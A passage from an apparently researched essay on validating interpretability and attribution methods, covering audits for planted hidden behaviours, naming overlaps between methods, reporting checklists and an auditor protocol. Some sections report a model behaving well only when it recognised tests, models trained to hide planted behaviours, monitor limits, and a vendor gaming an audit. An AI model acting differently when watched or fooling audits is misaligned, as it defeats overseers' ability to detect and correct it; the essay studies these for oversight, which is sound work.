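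An automated investigator could chat with the model and use one other tool. It then made ten guesses about the planted behaviour, and the run succeeded if any of them matched. Sheshadri and colleagues repeated this 16 times for each combination of model and tool.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Plain text completion, with prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
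| Generating the user's next message, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Forcing the first words of a reply, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without a helper model | 34.5–35.0% |
| Steering the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools need no access to the model's internals. Results for the five tools that use the internals depended on how the model was trained. On models trained with documents and the weaker anti-confession procedure, these five tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent. On models trained with conversations they made almost no difference, and after the stronger procedure they lowered success by 3.5 to 3.8 points. The most helpful of the five were a second kind of steering and activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Sparse autoencoders and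 the logit lens added little overall.

A method can look much better in a single case than it does on average. For one hidden bias, sparse autoencoder features raised the investigator's success from 1 of 16 runs to 8. But activation oracles raised it to 14, and two of the prompting tools with a helper model raised it to 15.

Part of the problem was the investigator, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. It often ignored a useful tool, followed false leads from a noisy one, or saw relevant evidence but didn't form the right hypothesis. The results therefore depend on both the tool and the investigator, and a stronger investigator might get more from the same tools. The success rate also doesn't count wrong guesses, so it can't show how often a tool leads to false alarms.

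### Whether planted answers resemble learned ones

The main objection to all these tests is that a behaviour planted by researchers may be easier to find than one that arose in ordinary training. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) compared the activations of 33 models with those of the same models before the behaviour was planted, using only the first few words of unrelated text. The differences revealed the subject of the training. An automated agent with this information identified the general aim more than twice as well, and specific details over 30 times as well, as agents that could only chat with the models. Mixing unrelated text into the training data mostly removed the traces.

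In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) planted three harmless behaviours in small language models with seven training procedures, and adjusted the training so that the models showed each behaviour about equally often. Even so, four interpretability methods detected the behaviours much more easily after some procedures than after others. The most realistic procedure, which altered some of the data in the model's original training, often made behaviours especially hard to detect. Behaviours that a model had copied from another model's outputs were usually harder still.

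Much of the variation in these scores comes from how the known answer was planted, which Campbell and Fiske would call method variance. The hidden-behaviour audits have the same problem. Averaged over tools, the investigator succeeded in 51.3 percent of runs on the easiest version of the 14 behaviours and 22.2 percent on the hardest.

Researchers can also obtain a known answer by experimenting on a behaviour the model already has, rather than planting one. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) automated such experiments. In one case, the language model Gemma 3 misstated the range of a short random-number function in 26 of 30 attempts. After the researchers renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in only 1 of 30. This shows, without relying on any interpretability tool, that the names caused the error.

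Karvonen and colleagues collected many such experiments and asked an agent to predict whether a given edit would change the model's behaviour. Activation oracles, sparse autoencoders and a tool that describes activations in words didn't improve its predictions for either of two models. The result held with three models as the agent and after an overnight automated search for better prompts and settings. They suggest that a planted behaviour stands out because it appears in the activations but nowhere in the prompt. The cause of a natural behaviour is usually in the prompt, and the tools list it without connecting it to the behaviour. The third tool's descriptions explicitly stated the causal link for only 0.6 percent of the edits that changed the behaviour.

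This is the best evidence so far that success on planted behaviours may not carry over to behaviours that weren't planted. But predicting the effect of an edit is a different task from finding a hidden behaviour, which could explain some of the difference in results. The study also left out gradient-based attribution, the only approach that consistently helped with planted rules. And it could include only behaviours that a change to the prompt can explain, while auditors most need interpretability tools when no such experiment is available.

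Zhong and colleagues argue that failure on a planted answer is informative, because a method that can't handle a simple, favourable case is unlikely to handle a harder one. The argument is reasonable for methods that work directly on the model under test, but weaker for sparse autoencoders. Both their study and the hidden-behaviour audits used autoencoders that other researchers had released for the original model, and these may have had no feature for something that training added later.

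A method's success in a test supports a claim about models like the ones tested. Suppose a method reports reliance on the metal marker for 90 of 100 classifiers that researchers trained to rely on it, and for 20 of 100 trained on images without markers. Suppose also that one in ten hospital classifiers relies on such a marker. If the method works equally well on the hospital classifiers, one with a positive report has a 33 percent chance of relying on the marker, and one with a negative report has a 1.4 percent chance. If naturally learned reliance is harder to detect and the method finds it only 45 percent of the time, those chances become 20 percent and 7.1 percent. A hospital that trusted the unrealistic test would therefore somewhat overestimate the risk after a positive report, and the risk after a negative report would be five times as high as it believed.

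## Deciding which methods to merge, split, rename or drop

Nobody can run dozens of attribution methods on every network, so test results should lead to decisions about which names to keep.

| Finding | Decision |
|---|---|
| Two methods are provably equal | Use one name and state the conditions of the proof |
| No test so far separates two methods | Make one the default and keep the other only where it costs less |
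| One name covers two target quantities | Use two names |
| A method fails a reliability or contrast test | Drop it for that use |

Two methods can also give different results because of how someone ran them. Sarpong and Commey therefore suggest three checks before reporting a disagreement. The first confirms that both methods explain the same output and score the same features. The second compares their baselines and value functions. The third reruns each method with a larger budget, such as more samples or integration steps, to measure its approximation error. Methods with different value functions estimate different quantities and need different names.

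### Four pairs

Gradient times input and ε-LRP are provably equal on networks whose only nonlinearities are ReLUs, if the ε-LRP code includes the bias in the denominator. A study of such a network should report them as one method, preferably under the name gradient times input, because that name describes the computation. Both names are still needed for networks with sigmoid or GELU units.

Interventional and conditional SHAP need separate names everywhere, and adding the adjective is enough to distinguish them. Conditional scores also need a note on how the software determines which inputs count as similar.

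An auditor who wants to find which input fields a model's decision depends on should keep relevance patching and drop the logit lens. In the experiments with planted decision rules, the logit lens's scores hardly depended on whether the model used a field. The logit lens may still be good for tracking how a prediction forms from layer to layer, which those experiments didn't test.

DeepLIFT and integrated gradients are nearly indistinguishable, but their scores have differed on an LSTM and on a network of two neurons. Integrated gradients is the better default because its scores depend only on the function the network computes. DeepLIFT is useful where hundreds of gradient evaluations per input would take too much compute, provided someone has compared the two methods on a sample of inputs to the same network.

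The second row of the table is the easiest to misuse, because a small study can miss a real difference. Suppose two methods have reliabilities of .84 and .85 and their scores correlate .80 across 60 classifiers. Correcting for noise gives .80/.845 = .95, which makes the methods look nearly identical. But the 95 percent confidence interval for the observed correlation runs from .69 to .88, so the corrected value could be as low as .81, in which case the methods would share only about two thirds of their variance. With 600 classifiers and the same correlation, the corrected interval would be .91 to .98, which would show that the methods are close but not the same.

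Blötner recommends that, before the analysis, researchers work out which outside criteria should correlate equally with two measures and which should not, and derive a cut-off for the overall similarity of the measures' patterns of correlations. This keeps them from choosing a cut-off that gives the answer they prefer.

### How psychologists look for scales to merge

The largest recent attempt at consolidation in psychology is by Wulff and Mata (2025), in *Semantic embeddings reveal and address taxonomic incommensurability in psychological measurement*. They used a public collection of personality questionnaires with 4,452 items, 459 scales and 277 construct labels. They fine-tuned a language model on 200,000 pairs of personality items and used it to convert each item into a vector of 768 numbers. They represented each scale by the average of its items' vectors, converted the labels with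 the same model, and measured the similarity of every pair of scales and every pair of labels.

Wulff and Mata tested these vectors by using them to predict the absolute size of the correlations between scales in people's answers. For items the model hadn't seen in training, the predictions correlated about .63 with the observed values, so wording accounts for about 40 percent of the variation in the size of these correlations.

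To set thresholds for "same" and "different", they assumed that the collection measures between 5 and 100 constructs. With 5 equally common constructs, about four fifths of all pairs would be different, so they counted the least similar 80 percent of pairs as different. With 100, one pair in a hundred would be the same, so they counted the most similar 1 percent as the same. A pair of scales is a candidate jingle if the labels count as the same and the contents as different, and a candidate jangle if the reverse is true.

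The search found 340 candidate jingles and 164 candidate jangles. One jingle involves two scales called "orderliness", one about cleanliness ("leave a mess in my room") and the other about tradition ("dislike routine"). One jangle involves the scales "happiness" and "forcefulness", which both contain items about self-confidence. Finding many of the jangles did not require a language model, because the paired scales shared an average of 3.8 items word for word.

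Finally, they grouped similar scales into clusters and gave each cluster the label that fitted best.

| Labels | Jingles | Jangles | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 277 (original) | 340 | 164 | 504 |
| 150 | 136 | 18 | 154 |
| 68 | 215 | 13 | 228 |

Wulff and Mata favour the version with 68 labels, which they say has 75 percent fewer labels and 58 percent fewer fallacies. The 58 percent figure is based on an original total of 540 fallacies, but elsewhere they give the total as 504, which would make the reduction 55 percent. They acknowledge that the thresholds are arbitrary and that changing them changes the number of fallacies.

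The last two rows also show that merging too much creates many more naming errors than it removes. Going from 150 labels to 68 removes 5 jangles but adds 79 jingles. Someone who cares more about a short list than about precise names might accept that.

### Why wording is weaker evidence for algorithms

Even in psychology, similar wording doesn't prove that two scales measure the same thing. *What are we really measuring?* warns that items can group together because they share vocabulary rather than because they tap the same psychological process. Hartman considers tools that compare wording a source of hypotheses about which constructs overlap, not a definitive test. *Escaping the Jingle-Jangle Jungle* calls for combining these tools with expert deliberation across the field.

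Similar wording is even weaker evidence of overlap for attribution methods than for questionnaires, because people respond to a questionnaire's words, whereas an algorithm's description has no effect on its output. A search by wording would probably miss the overlap between ε-LRP and gradient times input, whose descriptions sound unrelated, and wrongly group interventional and conditional SHAP, whose descriptions use almost the same vocabulary.

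Such a search could still suggest pairs to examine, for example among the 400 or more faithfulness metrics that Dembinsky and colleagues sorted by judgment. Researchers should then compare the formulas or outputs of each pair. One approach that takes little compute would be to run every method on the same small functions and networks, then cluster the methods by their scores. The result would depend on the chosen functions, since four methods give only two distinct results on x₁x₂ but four on x₁²x₂.

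### A checklist for attribution studies

To decide whether to merge or rename methods, we need to know what each study computed. In July 2026, Sarpong and Commey proposed a ten-item reporting checklist, which they do not present as an agreed standard. They fill it in for TreeSHAP applied to a credit-risk model. TreeSHAP is an algorithm that computes exact Shapley scores for decision-tree models.

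| Item to report | Credit-risk example |
|---|---|
| 1. Model and output | Gradient-boosted trees; probability of default |
| 2. What counts as a feature, and how scores are displayed | 14 columns of data |
| 3. Baseline or reference | 1,000 training records |
| 4. Value function or perturbation distribution | Interventional |
| 5. Path or sampling strategy | Exact calculation |
| 6. Axioms satisfied and not satisfied | Seven satisfied, including that scores add up |
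| 7. Approximation error, seeds and uncertainty | No sampling error |
| 8. Randomization test | Similarity below 0.1 to scores under random weights |
| 9. Faithfulness and stability | Infidelity of 0.012 with a little noise |
| 10. Failure modes that may apply | Income and debt-to-income ratio correlate .71 |

The first five items would expose most jingles, where one name covers different measures, because two studies that both report "SHAP values" would have to give their value functions. Under the sixth item, studies would also have to state any known equivalence that applies, so readers would know when a second method adds no evidence.

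The example shows that a completed checklist can look better than its evidence. The ninth item requires at least one measure of faithfulness and one of stability, but the example gives only infidelity. That score is based on small changes, while interventional SHAP replaces a value with those of other applicants, which can be a large change. The eighth entry refers to random weights, but a tree model consists of splits and leaf values, so it is unclear what the test randomized. None of the ten items requires a comparison with a second, similar target or a test on a model with a known answer.

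### A disclosure norm for causal claims

The checklist excludes circuits and sparse autoencoders. For these, Lin and Liu's *Position* proposed a disclosure norm in May 2026 for papers that claim a component causes a behaviour. Such a claim depends on identification assumptions, the conditions under which it follows from the data. For example, if activation patching changes the output, concluding that the patched component normally produces the behaviour requires assuming that the patch didn't switch on a dormant pathway.

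A paper that follows the norm would state in its abstract whether its claim is causal and, if so, how it identifies the cause. The main text would list the assumptions in a numbered section and give, for each core assumption, a test, an analysis of what happens if it is false, or a finding that would count against it. It would also explain how the conclusions change if the key assumptions fail.

Lin and Liu use the slogan "validation is not identification" to argue that researchers often report a validation metric, such as faithfulness, where they should state an assumption. A high faithfulness score shows that an intervention had the expected effect, but not why that effect identifies the proposed mechanism rather than another.

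They support the norm with two audits:

| | First audit | Second audit |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 10, chosen deliberately | 30 |
| Coders | 1 | 2 |
| Material | Abstract and main text | Title, abstract and publication details |
| Papers with a section on identification assumptions | 0 | 0 |
| Papers that use a validation metric in place of an assumption | 5 fully, 3 partly | 19 to 26, depending on the coding rule |

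The zero in the second audit is weak evidence because people reading only abstracts could hardly have found a section in the main text. The first audit is more informative, although it covers only 10 papers, 6 of which discussed some assumptions informally. The count of 19 to 26 is also uncertain. Agreement between coders, measured by Cohen's κ (0 for chance agreement, 1 for perfect agreement), was .43 for that question and .26 for whether a paper disclosed its assumptions. Lin and Liu acknowledge that neither audit can show how common the problem is across the field.

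The argument for the norm doesn't depend on the counts, however. Anyone who draws a causal conclusion from patching already relies on assumptions and can state them in a paragraph or two. To the objection that interpretability is engineering and not causal science, Lin and Liu reply that engineering papers can describe their results without causal language. Another objection is that authors would paste in standard text. Lin and Liu accept this risk and want reviewers to distinguish substantive assumptions from formalities.

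Disclosure would also make it easier to judge whether two methods are independent, because readers could see which assumptions they share.

### Foundations first

Researchers disagree about what should happen next, partly over whether to settle definitions before inventing more methods. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that definitions should come first. They used a language model to survey 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024, and found that 77 percent proposed a new method, while 11 percent formally defined any goal of explanation and 11 percent included a user study. These percentages are approximate, since the model's answers matched the researchers' own in 88 percent of a sample of only 25.

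In a survey of 34 researchers and practitioners, about 71 percent had used feature attribution, and together they named 16 different attribution methods. They more often chose a method because it was easy to implement (53 percent) or popular (47 percent) than because it had rigorous research behind it (29 percent). When asked about difficulties, 44 percent said they didn't know how to check the quality of an explanation, but about three quarters found the methods at least moderately helpful. Some of the 16 names could refer to the same computation on the networks these people used.

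Moshkovitz and colleagues propose asking whether a new paper defines its goal, makes claims that an experiment could refute, tests faithfulness to that goal, has a clear use, and evaluates the method in that use. They don't ask for a pause in developing methods, and they exempt research that studies model internals for scientific understanding.

Deep learning made great progress with methods that came before the theory. Moshkovitz and colleagues answer this objection by arguing that explainability lacks the clear signal of progress that deep learning had in measurably better predictions. Srinivas (2026), in *Explainability Research Must Focus on Foundations rather than Ad hoc Methods*, hopes for an equivalent of ImageNet, the image-classification challenge that gave computer vision a common goal.

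### Usefulness on tasks

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), from Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, recommends judging methods by how well they work on tasks. Researchers would choose a task with a measurable result, try the simplest methods first, and design new ones only if those fail. The task can be to understand a model, for example by finding a hidden goal that other researchers trained into it.

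The team's main example of what goes wrong otherwise is its own work on sparse autoencoders. It spent much of 2024 on them and judged progress by how accurately they reconstructed activations for a given number of active features. The team now thinks it would have learned faster by testing them on tasks. For instance, it had predicted that classifiers built on autoencoder features would work better on unfamiliar data, but this mostly turned out to be false. The autoencoders were still useful for discovering things nobody had thought to look for. The team reduced its work on them without concluding that they were useless. Similarly, the fourth row of the decision table drops a method for one use only.

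In another example, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour in existing tests because it recognized that they were tests. Subtracting a steering direction for that recognition raised the rate of misaligned behaviour to about 8 percent. The best direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and directions from autoencoders worked no better.

Anthropic's interpretability team has since moved the same way. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that over the past year the team has shifted from trying to understand models completely to research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

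Testing two methods on a task is a good way to decide which to use, but it can't establish whether they measure the same thing. They may succeed equally often because they compute the same quantity, or because the task is easy enough for two different quantities to work. The task may also be a poor substitute for the real goal. Google DeepMind gives the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now". It would score perfectly on a test made up of such admissions but miss strategic deception. To notice this problem, researchers need some account of what counts as deception, which is the kind of definition that Moshkovitz and colleagues want first. The two positions therefore differ mainly over whether the definition has to precede the experiments.

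### Many methods for many purposes

*Should we stop interpreting ML models because XAI methods are imperfect?* defends the continued use of several imperfect methods against what it calls "explainability perfectionism". It argues that a method should be judged by whether it does more good than harm, so a case in which it misleads is not enough reason to abandon it. Different methods also serve different purposes, such as ranking features, plotting a feature's effect or explaining one prediction, and in the author's experience their results are usually consistent with each other.

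This is a good argument against dropping a method everywhere because it failed somewhere. It is less helpful for choosing between methods, since the essay concedes that the net benefit can hardly be measured. The essay's main technical example is that SHAP values recover the coefficients of a linear model and the curves of an additive one. Those models have no interactions, so the example doesn't test the cases in which methods usually disagree. The argument also supports keeping methods only when they do different jobs, so it gives no reason to keep several names for methods that do the same job.

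### Merging too early and rewarding new names

Merging can erase a real distinction. Hartman warns that treating every overlap as redundancy encourages psychologists to merge constructs when they should be clarifying them. In one of his examples, a meta-analysis found that two forms of commitment to an employer, "affective" and "normative", correlate at about .63. Despite this large overlap, about 60 percent of the variance is unshared, and a merged scale could not show which form predicts whether someone resigns.

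Dropping a method can also be premature. Someone who abandoned Guided Backprop after the 2018 randomization test would have relied on the claim that it ignores the model, which later experiments refuted.

Keeping every name causes problems. Duplicates inflate the apparent agreement between methods, and in the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, 24 percent of respondents hadn't known which method to choose. Incentives also favour new names over mergers. According to Hartman, academic careers reward novelty, while practitioners want fewer and more usable constructs. *A fragmented field* finds that psychologists publish thousands of new constructs and measures each year and that most measures are rarely used. *Read my lips* (Bowling, Sessa and colleagues, 2026) calls the proliferation of constructs in workplace psychology "often incentivized" and proposes a temporary moratorium on new ones.

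A moratorium would suit interpretability less well, because the networks keep changing and a method designed for image classifiers may not work on a language model that reasons over many steps. Reviewers could address the incentive more directly by asking anyone who names a new method to identify a network on which its scores differ from those of the closest existing method by more than the noise in either, and to explain why the difference matters. Moshkovitz and colleagues want reviewers to treat problem formulation and the design of evaluations as contributions in their own right, and a proof that two methods coincide deserves the same credit.

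A study can make a merger reversible by, for example, listing ε-LRP as another name for gradient times input and stating the conditions under which the two match. Readers can then still find the older work, and anyone whose network breaks those conditions will know to treat the methods separately. If no test has yet separated two methods, the study should also keep both sets of scores, because a later, larger test may find a difference.

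## What an audit should require of interpretability evidence

In an audit, the company under examination may pick the interpretability method, and it wants a particular answer, whereas a researcher usually wants to find out what the answer is. If four of the five X-ray heatmaps highlight the metal marker, the company can submit the one that doesn't.

The selection of methods and images can weaken the evidence even when everyone acts in good faith. *PulmoSight-XAI* (2026) applied seven attribution methods to its own chest X-ray classifier and concluded that the classifier's predictions rest on relevant anatomy rather than quirks of the dataset. Five of the seven methods use gradients, so the seven are not independent sources of evidence. The heatmaps also came only from X-rays confirmed to show the condition in question. If a classifier raised its pneumonia score whenever an X-ray contained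 a marker, its most revealing mistakes would be on healthy X-rays, which this sample excluded.

### When the audited party chooses the explanation

In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) distinguish cooperative situations from adversarial ones. In a cooperative situation, such as debugging a model, everyone wants the most informative explanation. In an adversarial one, such as a bank refusing a loan, the party that provides the explanation benefits if nobody can contest the decision. The paper criticizes post-hoc explanations, which are computed after the fact for models that were not built to be interpretable.

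They argue that such an explanation has no uniquely correct form, so a provider can select a convenient one without lying or tampering with any code. Their examples use small tabular datasets:

| What the provider can choose | Example |
|---|---|
| The method | Four methods gave markedly different explanations of one model's prediction about one person's income |
| Which counterfactual to report | In a credit dataset, each person had more than 100 different sets of changes that would reverse the decision |
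| The model | Two models agreed on 94 percent of predictions, but their SHAP scores could differ even where the predictions matched |
| The reference data | In a toy example, comparing a person with their own group instead of with everyone moved almost all the credit to another feature |

An examiner must be able to query the model to check whether an explanation has anything to do with it. Bordt and colleagues argue that once she can query it, she should ignore the explanation and test the decisions directly, for example by comparing acceptance rates between groups on data she chose herself. With access to the source code, she could catch a rigged implementation, but she would still have no grounds for objecting to a defensible baseline.

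The examples show that providers have this freedom, though not how often they could use it to hide the one reason that matters.

One reply is that the argument applies only to explanations the provider controls. Bordt and colleagues accept that an examiner's direct tests may resemble some explanation methods, but say that what matters is who designs and runs them. Occlusion is such a test if the auditor chooses the X-rays and the patch. The provider still chooses the model, but the auditor is examining that model anyway.

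A second reply is that querying a model reveals only how it behaves when queried, which is a problem if the model can detect a test. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one copy of a language model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from that description. In the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, researchers used this tool to find cases where the model's activations represented the situation as an evaluation but its output didn't mention one. Because the training rewards accurate reconstruction, which doesn't guarantee that a description is true, the researchers checked their findings with other methods, such as varying the prompt. Bordt and colleagues were writing about models that score loan applicants, which don't behave differently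 when tested, so this reply limits the scope of their argument but doesn't refute it.

Developers increasingly need such tools for their own checks. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so reading a model's text may reveal less in the future. Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, but its interpretability team doesn't consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defense. Monitoring is a mostly cooperative use, because the developer is looking for its own problems. If the developer submitted the same readings to a regulator as proof of safety, the regulator would have to ask which readings the developer had left out.

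### How much a filing depends on the analyst

An audit is worth little if a second competent analyst would reach a different conclusion. Mahale (2026) tested this for circuits in *Explanation Multiplicity*, using GPT-2 small and the indirect object identification task. The preregistered study varied seven choices, taking every option from a published implementation. Of the 15,840 combinations that ran, 7,561 produced a circuit that met the size rule.

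A fixed program then turned each circuit into a statement that a provider might file with a regulator. The main version of the statement reports which layers do most of the work and whether the circuit is small, medium or large. The flip rate is the probability that two randomly chosen combinations lead to different statements:

flip rate = 1 − Σ n(n − 1) / [N(N − 1)]

N is the total number of combinations, n is the number that lead to a given statement, and the sum is over all the statements. The flip rate was 73.2 percent. With nine different statements, it could not have been much above 89 percent.

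The most common statement, from 41.1 percent of combinations, was that a large circuit mainly in the early layers produced the behaviour. The second most common, from 28.5 percent, was that a small circuit mainly in the late layers produced it. Two analysts who both followed published practice could therefore give a regulator contradictory accounts of the same model.

Standardizing any one choice would not solve the problem:

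| Choice that every analyst makes in the same way | Remaining flip rate |
|---|---|
| Metric for evaluating the circuit | 59.4% |
| How to ablate components | 70.1% |
| Objective for scoring connections | 70.2% |
| Rule for the circuit's size | 70.7% |
| Type of corrupted prompt | 70.9% |
| Wording of the prompts | 72.3% |
| Random seed, which selects the prompts | 73.1% |

As the last row shows, a provider could measure reliability by repeating one analysis with several seeds and reporting how well the results agree, but this would leave out almost all the disagreement between analysts.

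Under a rule Mahale proposes for regulators, a statement is "filable" at a tolerance α if the most common statement comes from at least 1 − α of the defensible combinations. Even a generous tolerance of 20 percent requires 80 percent agreement, but the circuits reached 41.1 percent. The simplest statement for a person affected by a decision had only two versions, yet it flipped 39.5 percent of the time.

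Mahale's comparison suggests that the circuits are not interchangeable, which would have allowed two analysts to describe different ones and both be right. Interchangeable circuits would succeed and fail on the same prompts. Two circuits were both right or both wrong on about 60 percent of prompts, but Cohen's κ was only .015, so almost all of that agreement is chance.

This answer rules out strict interchangeability, but it is less informative for very small and very large circuits. The smallest circuits were right on about half the prompts, no better than guessing between the two names. A competent analyst would discard them, but a third of the 7,561 statements came from circuits with only ten connections. The largest circuits were right on about 95 percent of prompts and agreed on about 92 percent, so for them a low κ means only that their rare errors fell on different prompts.

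The 73.2 percent figure therefore probably overstates how often careful analysts would disagree. A fairer comparison leaves size out of the statement and uses only circuits of equal size. The flip rate is then 27.1 percent, against 38.2 percent for random circuits, so the circuits carry information about where the behaviour is located. But the layers would still differ in more than a quarter of pairs. The study covers one small model and one task, and Mahale has planned a replication on a second model.

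### Stability rankings on chest X-rays

Heatmaps have a similar problem. Elangovan and Ting (2026), in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, trained three image networks to sort chest X-rays into five classes. All three had an AUC above 99 percent, where AUC is the probability that a classifier scores a random positive case above a random negative one. They compared each network's heatmaps before and after the last stage of training, using 2,430 X-rays that all three networks classified correctly both times. They measured stability as the Jaccard index of the bright regions in the two heatmaps.

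| Network | AUC | Stability with LayerCAM | Stability with Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 99.8% | .777 | .643 |
| DenseNet201 | 99.5% | .699 | .690 |
| ResNet50V2 | 99.8% | .519 | .383 |

The most stable network is InceptionV3 according to LayerCAM and DenseNet201 according to Grad-CAM++. Only the top two networks change places, though Elangovan and Ting call this a complete reversal. Both methods are variants of Grad-CAM, so the study doesn't show how a different kind of method, such as occlusion, would rank the networks. And because the last stage of training changed the networks' weights, a change in a heatmap may correctly reflect a change in the network.

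The result still supports their main demand, that a company claiming explainability for a medical device should name the attribution method in its submission to the regulator. They also want a new validation whenever the method changes, and checks that hospitals receive the method the regulator saw. They respond to the objection that methods measure different things and should be expected to disagree. If so, they say, a result from one method can't support a claim about stability in general. That is right, but naming the method doesn't stop a company from choosing the one with the most favorable result. Elangovan and Ting point out that a developer could report InceptionV3's .777 and omit the .643.

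They also recommend DenseNet201 for medical use because the two methods agree about it. This is less convincing because the methods are so closely related.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act deals with explanation in two main places. One is Annex IV, which lists what the provider of a high-risk system must put in its technical documentation. As Mahale quotes it, the list includes "the general logic of the AI system and of the algorithms" and an assessment of the measures needed to help people interpret the outputs.

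According to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86*, people affected by certain decisions have the right to obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. The deployer, meaning the organization that uses the system, such as a bank, must provide them. The right covers high-risk systems listed in Annex III, except those under point 2 (critical infrastructure). The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

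Neither provision names an interpretability method or says how accurate an explanation must be. The consumer organization BEUC says in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that explanations under Article 86 must enable people to challenge decisions. That requirement makes the setting adversarial, in the terms used by Bordt and colleagues.

An amendment of July 2026 postponed the main duties for high-risk systems. According to the National Law Review, the duties for stand-alone systems in Annex III, including those used in hiring and credit assessment, now begin on 2 December 2027. For AI in products already covered by safety legislation, such as medical devices, they begin on 2 August 2028, a year later than under the old schedule in FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026). A pneumonia classifier sold as a medical device would normally belong to the second group and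 not be covered by Article 86.

The start date for Article 86 is less clear. Before the amendment, it was due to apply from 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* describes the new schedule as covering sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, whereas the European Commission's *Article 86* places the right to an explanation in Chapter IX. The right may therefore already formally apply. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk have been postponed, so people may not be able to use it before December 2027.

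### A protocol for auditors

The ten-item reporting checklist described earlier would record most of the settings behind an explanation, but not who chose them or what they were chosen to show. An auditor could require seven things:

1. A claim and a target quantity, both fixed before anyone sees the results.
2. A method, with its settings and inputs, chosen by the auditor.
3. The method's reliability when repeated.
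4. A second method from a different family, such as one based on gradients if the first removes parts of the input.
5. A contrast target that a poor method could confuse with the first.
6. A test of the method on models with a known answer.
7. The range of results over all the choices the auditor considers defensible, listed in advance.

For the first item, Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, recommends writing the quantity as an average score over a stated distribution of inputs and a stated distribution of interventions. Changing either distribution changes the claim. If each score lies between 0 and 1, the number of independent tests needed for a margin of error ε with confidence 1 − δ is at most

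n = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

For a margin of 5 percentage points with 95 percent confidence, this gives 738 tests. The auditor has to fix that number in advance, because repeatedly checking the results and choosing when to stop based on them would invalidate the margin. Asiaee also gives intervals that remain valid however often the auditor checks. The simplest version would need about 4,170 tests for the same margin, but a version that adapts to the variance of the scores reduced that number by a factor of 10 to 30 in Asiaee's experiments.

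### An invented audit file

Suppose a vendor claims that its pneumonia classifier doesn't rely on the metal marker. As evidence, it submits Grad-CAM heatmaps for 100 X-rays, and the marker is among the brightest regions in only 6. The numbers in this example are invented.

The auditor first restates the claim in a testable form, which is that replacing the marker with ordinary tissue lowers the pneumonia output by more than 0.10 on at most 10 percent of X-rays that contain a marker. The auditor then selects 800 such X-rays, one per patient so that the cases are independent, and works through the other items.

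| Item | Result |
|---|---|
| Auditor's method: tissue replacement | The output falls by more than 0.10 on 144 of 800 X-rays, or 18% |
| Reliability | The drops from two sets of replacement tissue correlate .88 |
| Second method: integrated gradients | Its scores for the marker correlate .60 with the drops, and its own reliability is .80 |
| Contrast target: the letter "L" or "R" | Replacing the letter has the same effect on 2% of X-rays |
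| Known answer: 20 classifiers trained to use a marker, 20 trained without markers | Tissue replacement flags 19 and 1; the vendor's heatmap test flags 8 and 1 |
| Range: 4 kinds of replacement, 3 mask sizes, 2 ways of locating the marker | The vendor's claim fails in 21 of 24 combinations |

The margin of error for the first result is 4.8 points, so the true share is probably between 13 and 23 percent, above the limit of 10. Corrected for noise, the correlation between the two methods is .60/√(.88 × .80) = .72, so they largely agree about which X-rays are affected. The result for the letter shows that editing a small bright object near the edge doesn't always lower the output.

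In the known-answer test, the heatmap test missed 12 of the 20 classifiers that used a marker, which explains why the vendor's evidence looked reassuring. A dark marker on a heatmap is therefore weak evidence that a classifier ignores the marker.

The claim fails in 21 of the 24 combinations (87.5 percent), which satisfies Mahale's rule at a tolerance of 20 percent but not 10 percent. All three exceptions used the smallest mask, which left the rim of the marker visible. The auditor can report this but can't exclude the exceptions, because the auditor listed all 24 combinations as defensible beforehand.

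The vendor's claim is false as the auditor defined it. The auditor can also report that the marker raises the output by more than 0.10 on roughly 13 to 23 percent of marked X-rays, as measured by tissue replacement. Whether the marker changes any diagnoses depends on how many of those outputs cross the hospital's threshold.

### Costs and blind spots

Most of this takes little computation for an image classifier. The 24 combinations require 19,200 edited X-rays, which a small network can process quickly. Training 40 classifiers for the known-answer test takes more. The auditor also needs the vendor's permission to submit edited images and compute gradients.

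An outside auditor may be unable to complete the last two items for a large language model. Mahale's study needed 1,320 circuit searches on a model that is tiny by current standards, and only the developer could train 40 versions of a frontier model. An auditor could run the known-answer test on smaller models, but the method might work less well on the large one. If the auditor has to skip an item, they should state this in the verdict, and the claim should be narrower.

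The protocol tests only the claims someone thought to write down. The audit of the marker would not reveal that the classifier also relies on the type of scanner. Open-ended searches, like those in the hidden-behaviour audits, can suggest further claims, which the auditor should then test on new data.

A vendor could also prepare for the test by training the classifier to ignore the marker only in images that look edited. Edited X-rays differ slightly from real ones, and Bordt and colleagues note that a provider can change how a model responds to unusual inputs without affecting its ordinary decisions. To check for this, the auditor could compare marked X-rays with ones that technicians took without a marker, though the two groups of patients may differ in other ways. If the vendor updates the classifier after the audit, the verdict applies only to the old version.
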